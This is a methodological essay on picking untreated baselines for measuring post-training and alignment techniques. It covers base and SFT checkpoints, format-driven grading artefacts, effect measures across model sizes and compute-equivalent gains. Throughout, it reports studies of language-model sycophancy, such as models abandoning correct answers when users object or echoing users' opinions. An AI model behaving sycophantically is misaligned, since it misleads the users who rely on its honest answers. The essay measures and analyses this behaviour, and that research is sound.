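Using the raw base model as the counterpart holds size, architecture and pretraining data fixed. The difference between the two models' results then reflects everything the developer did after pretraining, so the comparison can support a claim about a whole post-training recipe but can't show which stage was responsible. The difference also includes any trouble the base model has answering in the expected format. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of a conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

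A prompt, such as the 14 invented conversations that Askell and colleagues used, can make a base model act more like an assistant. Comparing the trained model with a prompted base model shows what training adds beyond the effect of the prompt. Suppose a base model scores 40 without a prompt and 60 with one, and the RLHF model scores 65 with the same prompt. Training added 5 points to the prompted score, but if a paper reported only the unprompted 40 for the base model, training would appear to have added 25.

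The prompt is itself an alignment technique, though, and another prompt might have raised the base score to 50 or 64. A researcher also has to give the treated model the same prompt, or the effects of the prompt and the training can't be separated. Reporting scores for both models with and without the prompt takes four scores and avoids most of these problems.

### The supervised-only model

For preference training, the natural counterpart is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint it started from. Both models share the base model, the supervised data and the chat format, so the difference between them shows the effect of preference training. The comparison leaves out any effect of SFT on the property, so it can give a misleading impression of the finished model.

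Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7B and 8B models. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and counted how often it gave up the answer. In Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute made by applying its own post-training to Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, the SFT checkpoint gave up its answers most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage from SFT to Instruct. So with the SFT checkpoint as the counterpart, preference training looks helpful in Tülu 3 and harmful in OLMo 2.

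The Llama 3.1 base model changed at most about a fifth of its answers, regardless of its initial confidence, and every Tülu 3 checkpoint did worse. A paper that compared only the DPO checkpoint with the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint would correctly report an improvement but miss that SFT had introduced most of the problem.

The choice of counterpart can change the sign of the result. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, studied Google's PaLM base models and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. In the 8B model, instruction tuning raised the share of answers that repeated the user's opinion by 26.0%. The researchers then trained Flan-PaLM further on examples in which a claim's truth was independent of the user's opinion, and this lowered the share by 8.8%. If both figures are percentage points, the treated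 model was still about 17 points more sycophantic than the base model, which had no post-training.

Finding the right parent takes some care with other developers' models. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, required a base, a supervised and a preference-tuned checkpoint in each of seven lineages. For the supervised InternLM2 model, the model card (the developer's description of the model) lists InternLM2-Base as the starting point. The release called InternLM2 was the more obvious choice, but it had received additional pretraining, so using it would have added an unrelated difference to the comparison.

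### Equal training on neutral data

Comparing a treated model with a baseline-trained counterpart separates the effect of the extra training's content from the effect of its amount. In their tests of midtraining data, Walsh and colleagues showed how much extra training can raise a score even when the training text is ordinary. They trained copies of one fully pretrained 7B checkpoint on different mixtures, each for 50 billion tokens.

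| 7B model | Multiple-choice average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before midtraining | 69.6 | 59.8 |
| Midtrained on the ordinary pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 61.8 |
| Midtrained on better-filtered web and reference text | 75.2 | 63.1 |

The better text appears to add 5.6 points to the multiple-choice average when compared with the starting checkpoint, but it adds 1.2 when compared with a model that had the same training on ordinary text. The other 4.4 points came from continuing to train while gradually reducing the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) to zero. These are capability tests, but the same could happen on any safety test whose scores correlate with capability.

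Alignment researchers have begun to use this control. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained its treated model, a copy of Qwen3-14B Base, on invented documents about animal welfare and an equal amount of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The control got twice as much FineWeb-Edu and no invented documents. Both models then went through the same instruction tuning.

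Training on neutral data can itself change a model's score. The researchers note that the extra educational text may leave their control more capable than the base model. On a test where capability helps, that would make the invented documents look less effective than they were. Testing a third model with no extra training would show how much the neutral text changed the score.

For reinforcement learning, the untreated counterpart can be a model trained for the same number of updates with different rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports such an experiment on eight checkpoints from the SmolLM2 and OLMo 3 families. From each checkpoint, the researchers started ten separate runs of 500 updates. Two runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and eight gave random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so if both kinds of run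 raise a score by the same amount, rewarding correct answers can't be the reason. Safety researchers could use the same design when the reward is meant to encourage honesty or refusals.

### Pretraining again from scratch

When a technique alters the pretraining data, the untreated counterpart has to be a second model pretrained on the unaltered data, with the same architecture, number of tokens and later training. A later checkpoint from the treated run can't serve as the counterpart because it has also had the treatment. Rathi and Radford's experiment on filtering pretraining data needed this kind of control.

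The difference between the two models then reflects the change to the data, including its effects on everything the model learns afterwards, plus random variation between the runs. One pair of models can't show how large that variation is. If the change removes text, the filtered model either trains on fewer tokens, which mixes the effect of the filter with that of less training, or trains on replacement text, which may cause part of the difference.

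A second pretraining run for a 7B model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate. A 50-billion-token midtraining run takes about an eightieth of that. If a technique also works in midtraining, researchers can test it with much less compute by branching two midtraining runs from one pretrained checkpoint. The result may not hold when the technique is used from the start of pretraining.

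### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

Researchers need to know whether base models are sycophantic before they can attribute sycophancy to RLHF or measure how well a technique reduces it. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) describes tests of models trained at Anthropic. In one test, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks whether the model agrees with a claim on the same subject. For example, Alice, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), says she disagrees that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. Across many such questions, a model that ignored users' opinions would match them about half the time.

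Perez and colleagues found that agreement with the user rose steeply with model size, up to 52B parameters. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and large models with zero steps were already sycophantic. The researchers called this worrying but perhaps expected, because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views. If so, an untreated baseline at each size would show that RLHF did not cause most of the sycophancy in large models.

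nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, found the result startling. A base model predicts text, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this particular assistant shares the user's views, so strong agreement looked like a failure of calibration. The blogger ran the NLP questions on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, with no growth in agreement across sizes. An OpenAI employee added in a comment that the GPT-4 base model scored 56.7% on 1,000 questions. Two of the company's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, had agreed more than 90% of the time in an earlier and quicker run. Fine-tuning did not always have this effect, since text-davinci-001 agreed only about 60% of the time in that run.

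Readers looked for a technical explanation of the gap. One of the researchers behind the 2022 paper pointed out that they had counted how often the sycophantic answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Switching to their method changed the results very little. Anthropic's prompts also led into the answer with "I believe the best answer is", unlike nostalgebraist's. With that ending, davinci's agreement rose to 56.7% and davinci-002's fell to 52.6%, changes far too small to explain the gap.

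A commenter then suggested that Anthropic's "zero steps" model might not be a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a context-distilled model, one fine-tuned to behave as if it had just read the helpful-assistant prompt of 14 conversations. If Perez and colleagues had used that model, their baseline would already have been treated with an alignment technique, and its sycophancy would be much less surprising. But nostalgebraist had already asked Perez, who said the paper didn't use context distillation anywhere, including before RLHF. The commenter accepted this and called the result "pretty odd".

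Perez also explained that the prompt for the base models contained little more than the labels "Human" and "Assistant". He described the result as the share of assistants simulated under one basic prompt that show the behaviour, and agreed that other prompts might give different results. This limits any claim about what a base model "does", because the same model can continue a friendly discussion or a heated argument, depending on the text before it.

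Later work supports parts of both accounts. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM base models on the same kind of opinion questions and found that sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Sycophancy therefore grows with size in some base models other than Anthropic's. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion.

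Yao and colleagues argue that much of the wider disagreement comes from mixing two behaviours. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a factual question and measured how far it moved the model toward the suggested answer. They define the gap as log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), and the push as the amount by which the claim reduces that gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

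Every base model tested moved towards the suggested answer, usually more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Post-training made the original gap between the model's own answer and the suggested one two to twenty times larger, depending on the lineage and dataset. A tuned model could therefore change its answer less often than its base even if the claim influenced it just as much. By contrast, most of the tendency to give in when a user objects in a later message appeared after post-training. Studies that count changed answers to a single prompt and studies that add a later objection can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of checkpoints.

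This distinction does not settle the original dispute. Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist used the same NLP opinion questions, both in a single prompt, and got different results from base models. Yao and colleagues tested factual questions on open models, so their results can't explain what happened with either company's models. They also checked larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, up to 72B, and found the push held at every size, so the growth Perez and colleagues saw may be specific to opinions or to certain training data. Outsiders can't retrain or inspect Anthropic's 2022 models, and neither company has published enough about its data to explain the difference.

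### A comparison with the wrong checkpoint

Perez could answer the question about the "zero steps" model because he knew how his team had made it. But even a team's own records can be misleading. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B multilingual model with reinforcement learning and compared it with a supervised checkpoint that they later discovered was the wrong one. Reinforcement learning had started from a checkpoint saved partway through the final pass over the supervised data, but they had compared the model with the checkpoint from the end of the previous pass.

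| Benchmark | Reported change | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | +40.00 | +1.46 |
| MMLU | −0.78 | +9.47 |
| CrossSum-Indic (summarisation) | −10.87 | +5.81 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | +2.26 | −0.12 |

The model scored 74.38 on AIME 2025 after reinforcement learning, and the checkpoint it started from scored 72.92. If the treated score was the same in the earlier comparison, the wrong checkpoint must have scored about 34. Nearly all of the apparent gain in competition mathematics therefore came before reinforcement learning began. On MMLU, using the wrong checkpoint made a clear gain look like a slight loss, so reducing every reported gain would not have corrected the results.

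Raj and colleagues report that their checks missed the mistake because nearly all the baseline scores matched. They found it through the file path their evaluation software had recorded for the model. A paper can let its readers make this kind of check. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists every OLMo 2 checkpoint it uses with a snapshot hash, a code that identifies the exact version of the files. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the researchers reran the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B and recorded which checkpoint each stage started from and which data version it used.

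### Assistant data in base models

Even the correct base checkpoint may have had some of the treatment. OLMo 2's first pretraining stage used web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedias. Its base model also went through midtraining, where Walsh and colleagues added FLAN, a large collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers. FLAN made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mixture for the 7B model, or roughly 8 billion tokens. Google had used the same kind of data to turn PaLM into Flan-PaLM, so one model family's post-training data can be part of another's base training.

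The midtraining data also contain a lot of text written by chat models. Walsh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write mathematics problems and solutions. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rewrite millions of programming-style answers into about 6.5 billion tokens of worked explanations and conversations between students. A model can pick up an assistant's manner from such text before supervised fine-tuning.

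Adding instruction data can change the base score a great deal, but it doesn't always improve it. In the 50-billion-token trials, it raised the score on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems from 28.5 to 46.0. When the mixture already contained dedicated mathematics data, it lowered the score from 52.0 to 46.5. These trials did not test refusals, honesty or sycophancy. Wei and colleagues saw sycophancy rise after instruction tuning, so a base model with FLAN in its midtraining could plausibly already show some of that effect. The difference between Instruct and base would then understate the effect of instruction data.

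Test questions can also end up in the baseline's training data. Researchers on *Gaperon* (2025), a project that trained English and French language models, deliberately midtrained on benchmark test questions. They could match the benchmark scores of leading models but not greatly exceed them. They point out that when a developer keeps its data closed, outsiders can only trust that it excluded such questions. An untreated model that was trained on a safety benchmark may score so well that a useful technique has little room to improve it.

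The OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from just before midtraining is public, so a researcher can compare it with the released base model on a safety test. If the two score about the same, midtraining probably made little difference to the baseline. If they differ, instruction data are only one possible cause, because midtraining also added mathematics and better web text and reduced the learning rate. Isolating the effect of the instruction data would take two midtraining runs, one with those data and one with ordinary text in their place. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the institute's next generation of models, describes the same division of base training into stages, so the question of how midtraining affects the baseline applies to those models too.

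Researchers can disclose the problem in a few lines by naming the exact base checkpoint, saying whether it comes before or after midtraining, and giving the number of tokens of instructions, conversations and model-written text in each stage. If the model's data is closed, they should say that these amounts are unknown and call the counterpart a "released base model", which is a weaker claim than "untreated". The comparison can still measure the effect of what the developer added after that release.

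## Testing a base model fairly

Even when researchers compare against the right checkpoint, a base model can do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to the property they want to measure. It may ignore a request to end with a single letter. It may give the right answer, then keep writing and answering new questions until it reaches the output limit. Or it may answer in a form that the grading program doesn't recognise, which most grading programs count as wrong. Post-training tends to fix these problems whatever else it does, so the technique's measured effect includes the fix.

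An untreated model can score zero even when it reaches correct answers. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a study of fine-tuning small models on procedural skills, the untreated Qwen3.5-4B model scored 0 out of 200. For 167 of the 200 tasks, a program looked for a last line beginning with ANSWER. The researchers spot-checked the model's outputs and found reasoning that reached the correct answer but lacked that line. Fine-tuning could have raised the score just by teaching the model to write it.

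### How unreadable answers create a false effect

If a test counts unreadable answers as wrong, then

score = r × a

where r is the share of answers that the grader can read and a is the share of those that are right. Suppose a technique has no effect on how often a model is right. Treated and untreated models are both right on 70% of their readable answers, at both sizes, and the treated models' answers are always readable.

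| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers, untreated | 40% | 5% |
| Untreated score | 42.0 | 66.5 |
| Treated score | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Apparent technique effect | 28.0 | 3.5 |

The technique appears to lose seven eighths of its effect as the model grows, although it only made answers readable. Publishing an untreated baseline at each size makes this error look like a trend rather than preventing it.

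Researchers who record r and a separately can split the apparent effect into two parts, with T for treated and U for untreated:

score_T − score_U = (r_T − r_U) × a_T + r_U × (a_T − a_U)

The part before the plus sign comes from readability and the rest from accuracy. In the example, the accuracy part is zero at both sizes.

A pilot experiment in Lyu (2026), *Same Answer, New Box*, had almost this result. Lyu gave 500 MMLU questions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to a version that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning. Lyu's grading program found an answer in 54.8% of the untreated model's outputs and 75.8% of the treated model's. When it found one, the untreated model was right 55.8% of the time and the treated model 56.7%. The treated model therefore scored 12.4 points higher overall, and by the formula, all but half a point of that gain came from readability.

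Leaving out the unreadable answers to correct for this can bias the score, because they aren't a random sample. In the main experiment, Lyu had language models read 1,120 responses from untreated models. About 64% were right where the grading program had found an answer, but the language models found the right answer in 39% of those where it had found none. Leaving out the unreadable answers would therefore have made the untreated models look better than they were. In the example above, if half of the small model's unreadable answers were right, its true score would be 62, and 8 of the 28 points would be a real gain.

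On jailbreak tests the error runs the other way, because a weak base model's useless output counts as safe and raises the untreated score.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to avoid written answers. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, distinguishes two forms of multiple-choice test. In one, the model sees labelled options and must predict the right label. In the other, called the cloze form, researchers calculate the probability the model gives to the text of each option and take the most probable as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can't lose points for format. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project on pretraining data, used the cloze form because earlier work had found that models choose labels at random early in training.

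Cloze scores depend on how researchers adjust for answer length, because every extra token makes an answer less probable. Suppose a model gives each token of a three-token answer a probability of 0.5, and each token of a six-token answer 0.6. The short answer has the higher total log-probability (−2.1 against −3.1), but the long answer has the higher average per token (−0.51 against −0.69). *FineWeb2* divides by the number of tokens, which is safe there because all its models split text into tokens the same way.

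Researchers also have to use the same form of a test for both models. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, offers the cloze form for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned ones. That lets each kind of model take the test, but the difference between their scores would not measure a technique's effect. The cloze form is also of little use for testing properties that appear only in free writing, such as how a model refuses a request or whether it gives in halfway through a conversation.

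When a base model has to write, the usual remedy is to put a few solved questions before the real one to show it what an answer looks like and where to stop. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models typically need such examples to answer with an option label. But the examples can also reveal something about the content of a good answer, so the treated model should get them too.

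Another approach is to give both models one neutral template that asks for a simple form of answer. The form chosen can change the result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model did worse than the base model on commonsense reasoning, a deficit the researchers put at 3.0 points. When they repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only a letter, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. The letter-only template didn't work for logic questions, where the base model scored 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

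A longer output limit helps a model that is still working towards its answer. If the model has already answered and keeps writing, a longer limit won't help, but researchers can end the output where a new question begins. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises checking how many outputs the limit cut off before trusting any score from a reasoning model. However, a high cut-off rate doesn't show which problem a model has. In Lyu's main experiment, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on 98.7% of questions, and the grading program found an answer in only 6.7% of its outputs.

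The remaining option is a grader that matches meaning. *Procedural-skill SFT* used a language model to extract answers from the untreated model's text. But a grader can be too lenient. One loose program that Lyu tried found answers in 10.0% of the base model's outputs that contained none, and in 4.2% of the treated model's. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the experiment with random rewards, fifteen of the runs on school mathematics scored 50% or more when the grader accepted any correct number it could extract. All fifteen fell below 50% when the grader also required the requested answer line.

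A strict grader also measures a model's habits, so *What Broke & Why* goes too far when it concludes from such cases that strict grading is accurate. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), the strict rule ended a response at the first answer tag, even if the model had only repeated the placeholder from its instructions. Instruction tuning raised one model's strict score from 13.8% to 26.3%. When the researchers let such responses continue, the score was about the same before and after tuning. Grading the same stored outputs both ways takes little work, and a large gap between the results is a warning that format is affecting the comparison.

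Some researchers instead restrict the test to questions that both models can already answer, which removes some differences in knowledge but not in format.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning for reasoning

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from capability research on reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, mostly to mathematics problems. They show how large the error can get, but not how large it is for alignment techniques.

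Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked at seven widely shared papers on this kind of training, some of which reported gains from random rewards. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with scores from the model's developer or from standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting score was well below these outside scores, and in several, even the trained model scored below them. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, answer parsing, sampling settings and output limits could have produced much of the improvement without any training.

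One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported a starting score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The same model scored 64.3% in an earlier standardised evaluation and about 64% in two other papers. *Spurious Rewards* reported gains of 28.8 points from correct rewards, 21.4 from random rewards and 16.4 from rewarding the answer format alone. If the starting score is raised to 64.3% and the final scores stay the same, the gains fall to about 13.5, 6 and 1 points.

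That calculation assumes that the outside evaluation would not have raised the trained models' scores as well. A commenter made this objection on LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. The published numbers were equally consistent with an evaluation that added 15 points to every model's score. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting all the models in one setup would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The commenter decided that the papers had given too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were wrong. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) later described the essay as an attempt to replicate the seven papers, but the essay only compared published numbers.

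Lyu's main experiment comes closer to the test the commenter wanted. It compares base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning in between, and the developers had released both versions. Lyu generated answers to three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the training domain, including MMLU, and graded the same outputs twice. One grading used programs copied from public code, most of which look first for a boxed answer, the usual notation for a final answer in mathematics. The other used a single program that accepts any clearly stated answer, boxed or not.

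Four pairs of 7B models showed a gain clear enough to analyse. Their average gain was 22.5 points when scored with the public programs but 4.0 with Lyu's program, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. The figure was 77% when language models scored the responses instead. Among outputs with a readable answer, 29.5% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 66.9% of the trained models'. The choice of program could even turn a gain into a loss. For one pair of models on one benchmark, public programs scored identical text as a gain of 30.6 points, a gain of 1.0 and a loss of 1.8.

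Lyu also tested a 32B pair, for which only 2.1% of the reported gain came from formatting (95% interval: −18.5% to 19.9%). When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its outputs, compared with 42.2% for the 7B base models.

| Grader | 7B pairs | 32B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Public programs | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| One program for both models | 4.0 | 10.2 |

The benefit of reinforcement learning seems to halve at the larger size with the public programs, but more than doubles when one program grades both models. This shows that the grader alone can reverse an apparent trend. It doesn't establish how the true effect changes with size, because the 32B model was also trained with a different recipe from a different laboratory. The 82% is not an estimate of the error in published results, because Lyu used new prompts and did not reproduce any published evaluation.

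Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied output limits. The study compares 20 models trained with reinforcement learning, from 1.5B to 32B, with the models they started from. Those were already reasoning models that write long derivations, so they were not base models, but they raise the same problem of unfinished answers. Yang sampled eight answers to each problem and split the change in score much as in the formula above, with finished answers in place of readable ones. (Yang also separates out problems that only one of the two models ever solved, which added at most 2.1 points on any problem set.)

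At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score, which happens to match Lyu's figure. Yang then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens on the problems where the trained models had finished more often and scored higher. On the problems picked at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the lower limit. On those picked at 8,000 tokens, it rose from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%.

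A low output limit can also make training look harmful. The 14B and 32B models had learned to write longer derivations, so at the two lower limits they finished less often than their starting models and scored worse. A researcher who tested every size at 8,000 tokens could conclude that the technique helps some small models and harms large ones. Yang recommends comparing the models at or above the output limit used in training and reporting the share of answers that finish.

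When a language model regraded the physics answers that Yang's strict grader had rejected, it accepted 3–6% of those from the 1.5B and 1.7B models and 10–17% of those from the 4B to 32B models. A strict grader can therefore hide part of the larger models' ability, and answers don't always become more readable as models get larger.

Reinforcement learning may still teach more than format. For 16 of Yang's 20 models, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers at the training limit, and in all 16 the trained model was right more often on finished physics problems. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write step-by-step instructions, tested the format explanation directly by giving the same post-training to checkpoints from different points in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. If the gains were mostly format, weak checkpoints should have gained about as much as strong ones.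 But reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.33 to the final one. These checkpoints had been through supervised fine-tuning first, which had probably already taught them most of the format.

In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a short stage of reinforcement learning mostly taught the expected answer format. A raw base model's average reward rose from 0.002 to 0.131, while rewards stayed flat or fell for checkpoints that already used that format.

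### When the prompt becomes a treatment

Researchers can also help the base model too much. Lyu describes a study by Wang and Heckel (2026) that used reinforcement learning at test time to adapt every model, including the base models, to the benchmark's format and question types. The gap between the fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared. One explanation is that the original gap came mostly from the fine-tuned models' familiarity with the test. But the adaptation changed the base models' parameters, so they were no longer untreated, and it may have taught them some of what the fine-tuned models had learned.

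*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) shows a narrower way to do this. To test whether rewarding a model for confident answers improved its reasoning or just its format, the researchers trained a control that was rewarded only for using the right format. The confidence reward generally did better, though the two were about equal on some tests. Because the control's reward didn't depend on the answer's content, the comparison removed much of the format effect without deliberately training the control in the behaviour under study.

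A prompt this narrow is harder to write for an alignment test. Suppose a base model has to answer harmful requests, and the prompt contains five examples to show it the format. If the examples include polite refusals, they demonstrate the behaviour the technique is supposed to produce, and the technique will seem to add little. If all five are helpful answers to ordinary questions, they may encourage the base model to comply with everything, and the technique will seem to add more than it does. A mixture avoids both extremes, but the researcher still has to choose the proportions. Running the test with several sets of examples shows how much the untreated score depends on that choice.

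How much a prompt should help the base model also depends on the claim being tested. Chandak and colleagues admit that it is "not fully fair" to compare a base model that has seen worked examples with a trained model that hasn't. They defend the comparison because the papers claimed better reasoning, and training should at least beat a prompt that requires no training. A developer deciding whether a technique is worth using can reasonably take the best prompted base model as the baseline. But to measure everything that training changed, the developer needs a prompt that makes the base model's answers readable while influencing their content as little as possible.

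## Calculating a technique's effect at each model size

Once researchers have a fair untreated score at every size, they can calculate the technique's effect by subtraction. But their choice of measure can affect whether the technique seems to get stronger or weaker as models grow.

Let s be the model size, y₀(s) the untreated score at that size and y₁(s) the treated score. Then, for a small size S and a large size L,

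technique effect at size s = y₁(s) − y₀(s)

size interaction from S to L = [y₁(L) − y₀(L)] − [y₁(S) − y₀(S)]

The table gives an invented example, in which the score is the percentage of test prompts that a model handles safely.

| | 1B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated score | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Treated score | 60% | 75% | 88% |
| Technique effect | 20 points | 15 points | 8 points |
| Share of failures removed | 33% | 37.5% | 40% |
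| Change in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The size interaction is −5 points from 1B to 8B and −12 points from 1B to 70B.

### Points, failures and log-odds

The bottom two rows of the table come from these formulas, with scores written as fractions:

share of failures removed = (y₁ − y₀) / (1 − y₀)

change in log-odds = ln[y₁ / (1 − y₁)] − ln[y₀ / (1 − y₀)]

The odds are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 80% has odds of 4. The technique multiplies the odds by 1.8 at 70B, from 4 to 7.3, and by 2.25 at 1B. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

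Between 1B and 70B, the technique's effect falls by more than half in points and by a quarter in log-odds, but the share of failures it removes rises. A researcher could therefore use the same six scores to report that the technique weakens or improves as models get larger.

Percentage points are the easiest measure to use when making a decision about one model. If the 70B model receives a million prompts like those in the test, the technique prevents about 80,000 failures. The share of failures removed is more useful when a developer has a target such as halving the failure rate, which this technique doesn't achieve at any size.

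Log-odds help compare effects across model sizes because they have no upper limit. A technique that multiplied the odds by 2.25 at every size would produce treated scores of 60%, 77% and 90%. Its effect would fall from 20 points to 17 and then 10 because the larger models have fewer failures left to fix. So the effect in the example would have shrunk by 10 of the 12 points even if the effect on the odds had stayed the same.

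But a constant effect on the odds is only one possible meaning of "equally effective". A separate program that blocks a third of every model's unsafe answers works equally well on all of them, but its effect in log-odds would fall with size. Researchers need to choose the measure before they see the results, based on how the technique works or how they will use it. If they also publish the raw scores, readers can calculate the other measures.

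### Splitting a published gain

Suppose a developer compares the untreated 1B model with the treated 70B model and announces a gain of 48 points. As in the *StepSafe* example, the untreated score of the large model splits this gain into scale and technique:

y₁(L) − y₀(S) = [y₀(L) − y₀(S)] + [y₁(L) − y₀(L)] = 40 + 8

This calculation first makes the model larger and then treats it. Treating the small model first gives a different split:

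y₁(L) − y₀(S) = [y₁(S) − y₀(S)] + [y₁(L) − y₁(S)] = 20 + 28

Here the technique contributes 20 points and scale contributes 28. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but their technique effects differ by 12 points, which is the size of the interaction. If the technique had the same effect at both model sizes, the order would not matter.

A developer deciding whether to use the technique on the 70B model needs the 8-point figure, because without the technique that model would score 80%. The 20-point figure is the 1B model's gain. Averaging the two figures would give 14 points, which is not the gain of either model.

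The order also affects which baselines a team needs. Many teams would naturally test a technique on a small model, with and without treatment, and then train only a treated large model. They would have scores of 40, 60 and 88 and could calculate only the 20 + 28 split. To find the 8-point effect on the model they plan to release, they also need the untreated 70B score.

### The effect expressed as training compute

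A ten-point gain on an honesty test and a ten-point gain on a refusal test may represent very different improvements. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute as a common unit for comparing techniques that improve capabilities. They start with a model trained with compute C, apply the technique and measure the new score. Then they estimate C′, the compute that an untreated model would need to reach that score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, or the compute-equivalent effect when a technique may also lower a score.

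The example assumes that all the models trained on the same number of tokens, so compute is proportional to size. The treated 1B model matches the untreated 8B model at 60%, so its compute-equivalent effect is 8. The treated 8B model scores 75%, three quarters of the way from the untreated 8B score to the untreated 70B score. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of size shows that an untreated model of about 41B would match that score, so the effect is 5.1.

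In the example, the treated 70B model scores 88%, higher than any untreated model. Extending the line between the untreated 8B and 70B scores past 70B gives a compute-equivalent effect of 2.4. Extending it in log-odds gives 3.8, because the same step in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near 100%. The scores alone show only that the effect is greater than 1, assuming untreated scores keep rising with size.

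The answer also depends on the number of training tokens. If developers had increased tokens in proportion to parameters, compute would have grown with the square of model size, and the effect of 8 at 1B would have been 64.

Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other papers and often could give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7B model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, beat the 175B GPT-3 on several tests. They estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so they put Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain above 20 on those tests. The same model's gain can vary greatly between tests. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, they put the gain above 3,900 for instruction following and above 130 on some other language tests. On many more tests they found no gain. They warn that a gain of 5 on one test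 doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to improve many abilities.

Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain only at the scale in the original paper, and it can be different at another scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The researchers measured loss, a penalty that is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. To reach a loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. (They had first subtracted an estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove.)

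For alignment, the larger problem is that some untreated scores hardly change with compute. If untreated models of every size refuse about 50% of harmful requests and a technique raises this to 90%, extra pretraining may never match that, and the ratio has no useful value. If untreated scores fall with size, as they often do for sycophancy, the matching model may be a smaller one, in which case a technique that works would have an effect below 1. The measure therefore works best for properties that change steadily in one direction as models grow.

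### Filtering medical text out of pretraining

Medical knowledge is such a property. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used the compute-equivalent effect to measure how well filtering removes it. They wanted to know whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. Their models were too small to show much dangerous ability, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

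The researchers pretrained a separate series of models for each treatment, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The untreated baseline series was trained on unfiltered educational web pages. For another series, they removed whole documents that a classifier had marked as medical. Two more series filtered individual tokens. In loss masking, medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In token removal, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. They measured each model's loss on medical research papers, where a higher loss meant the filter had worked better.

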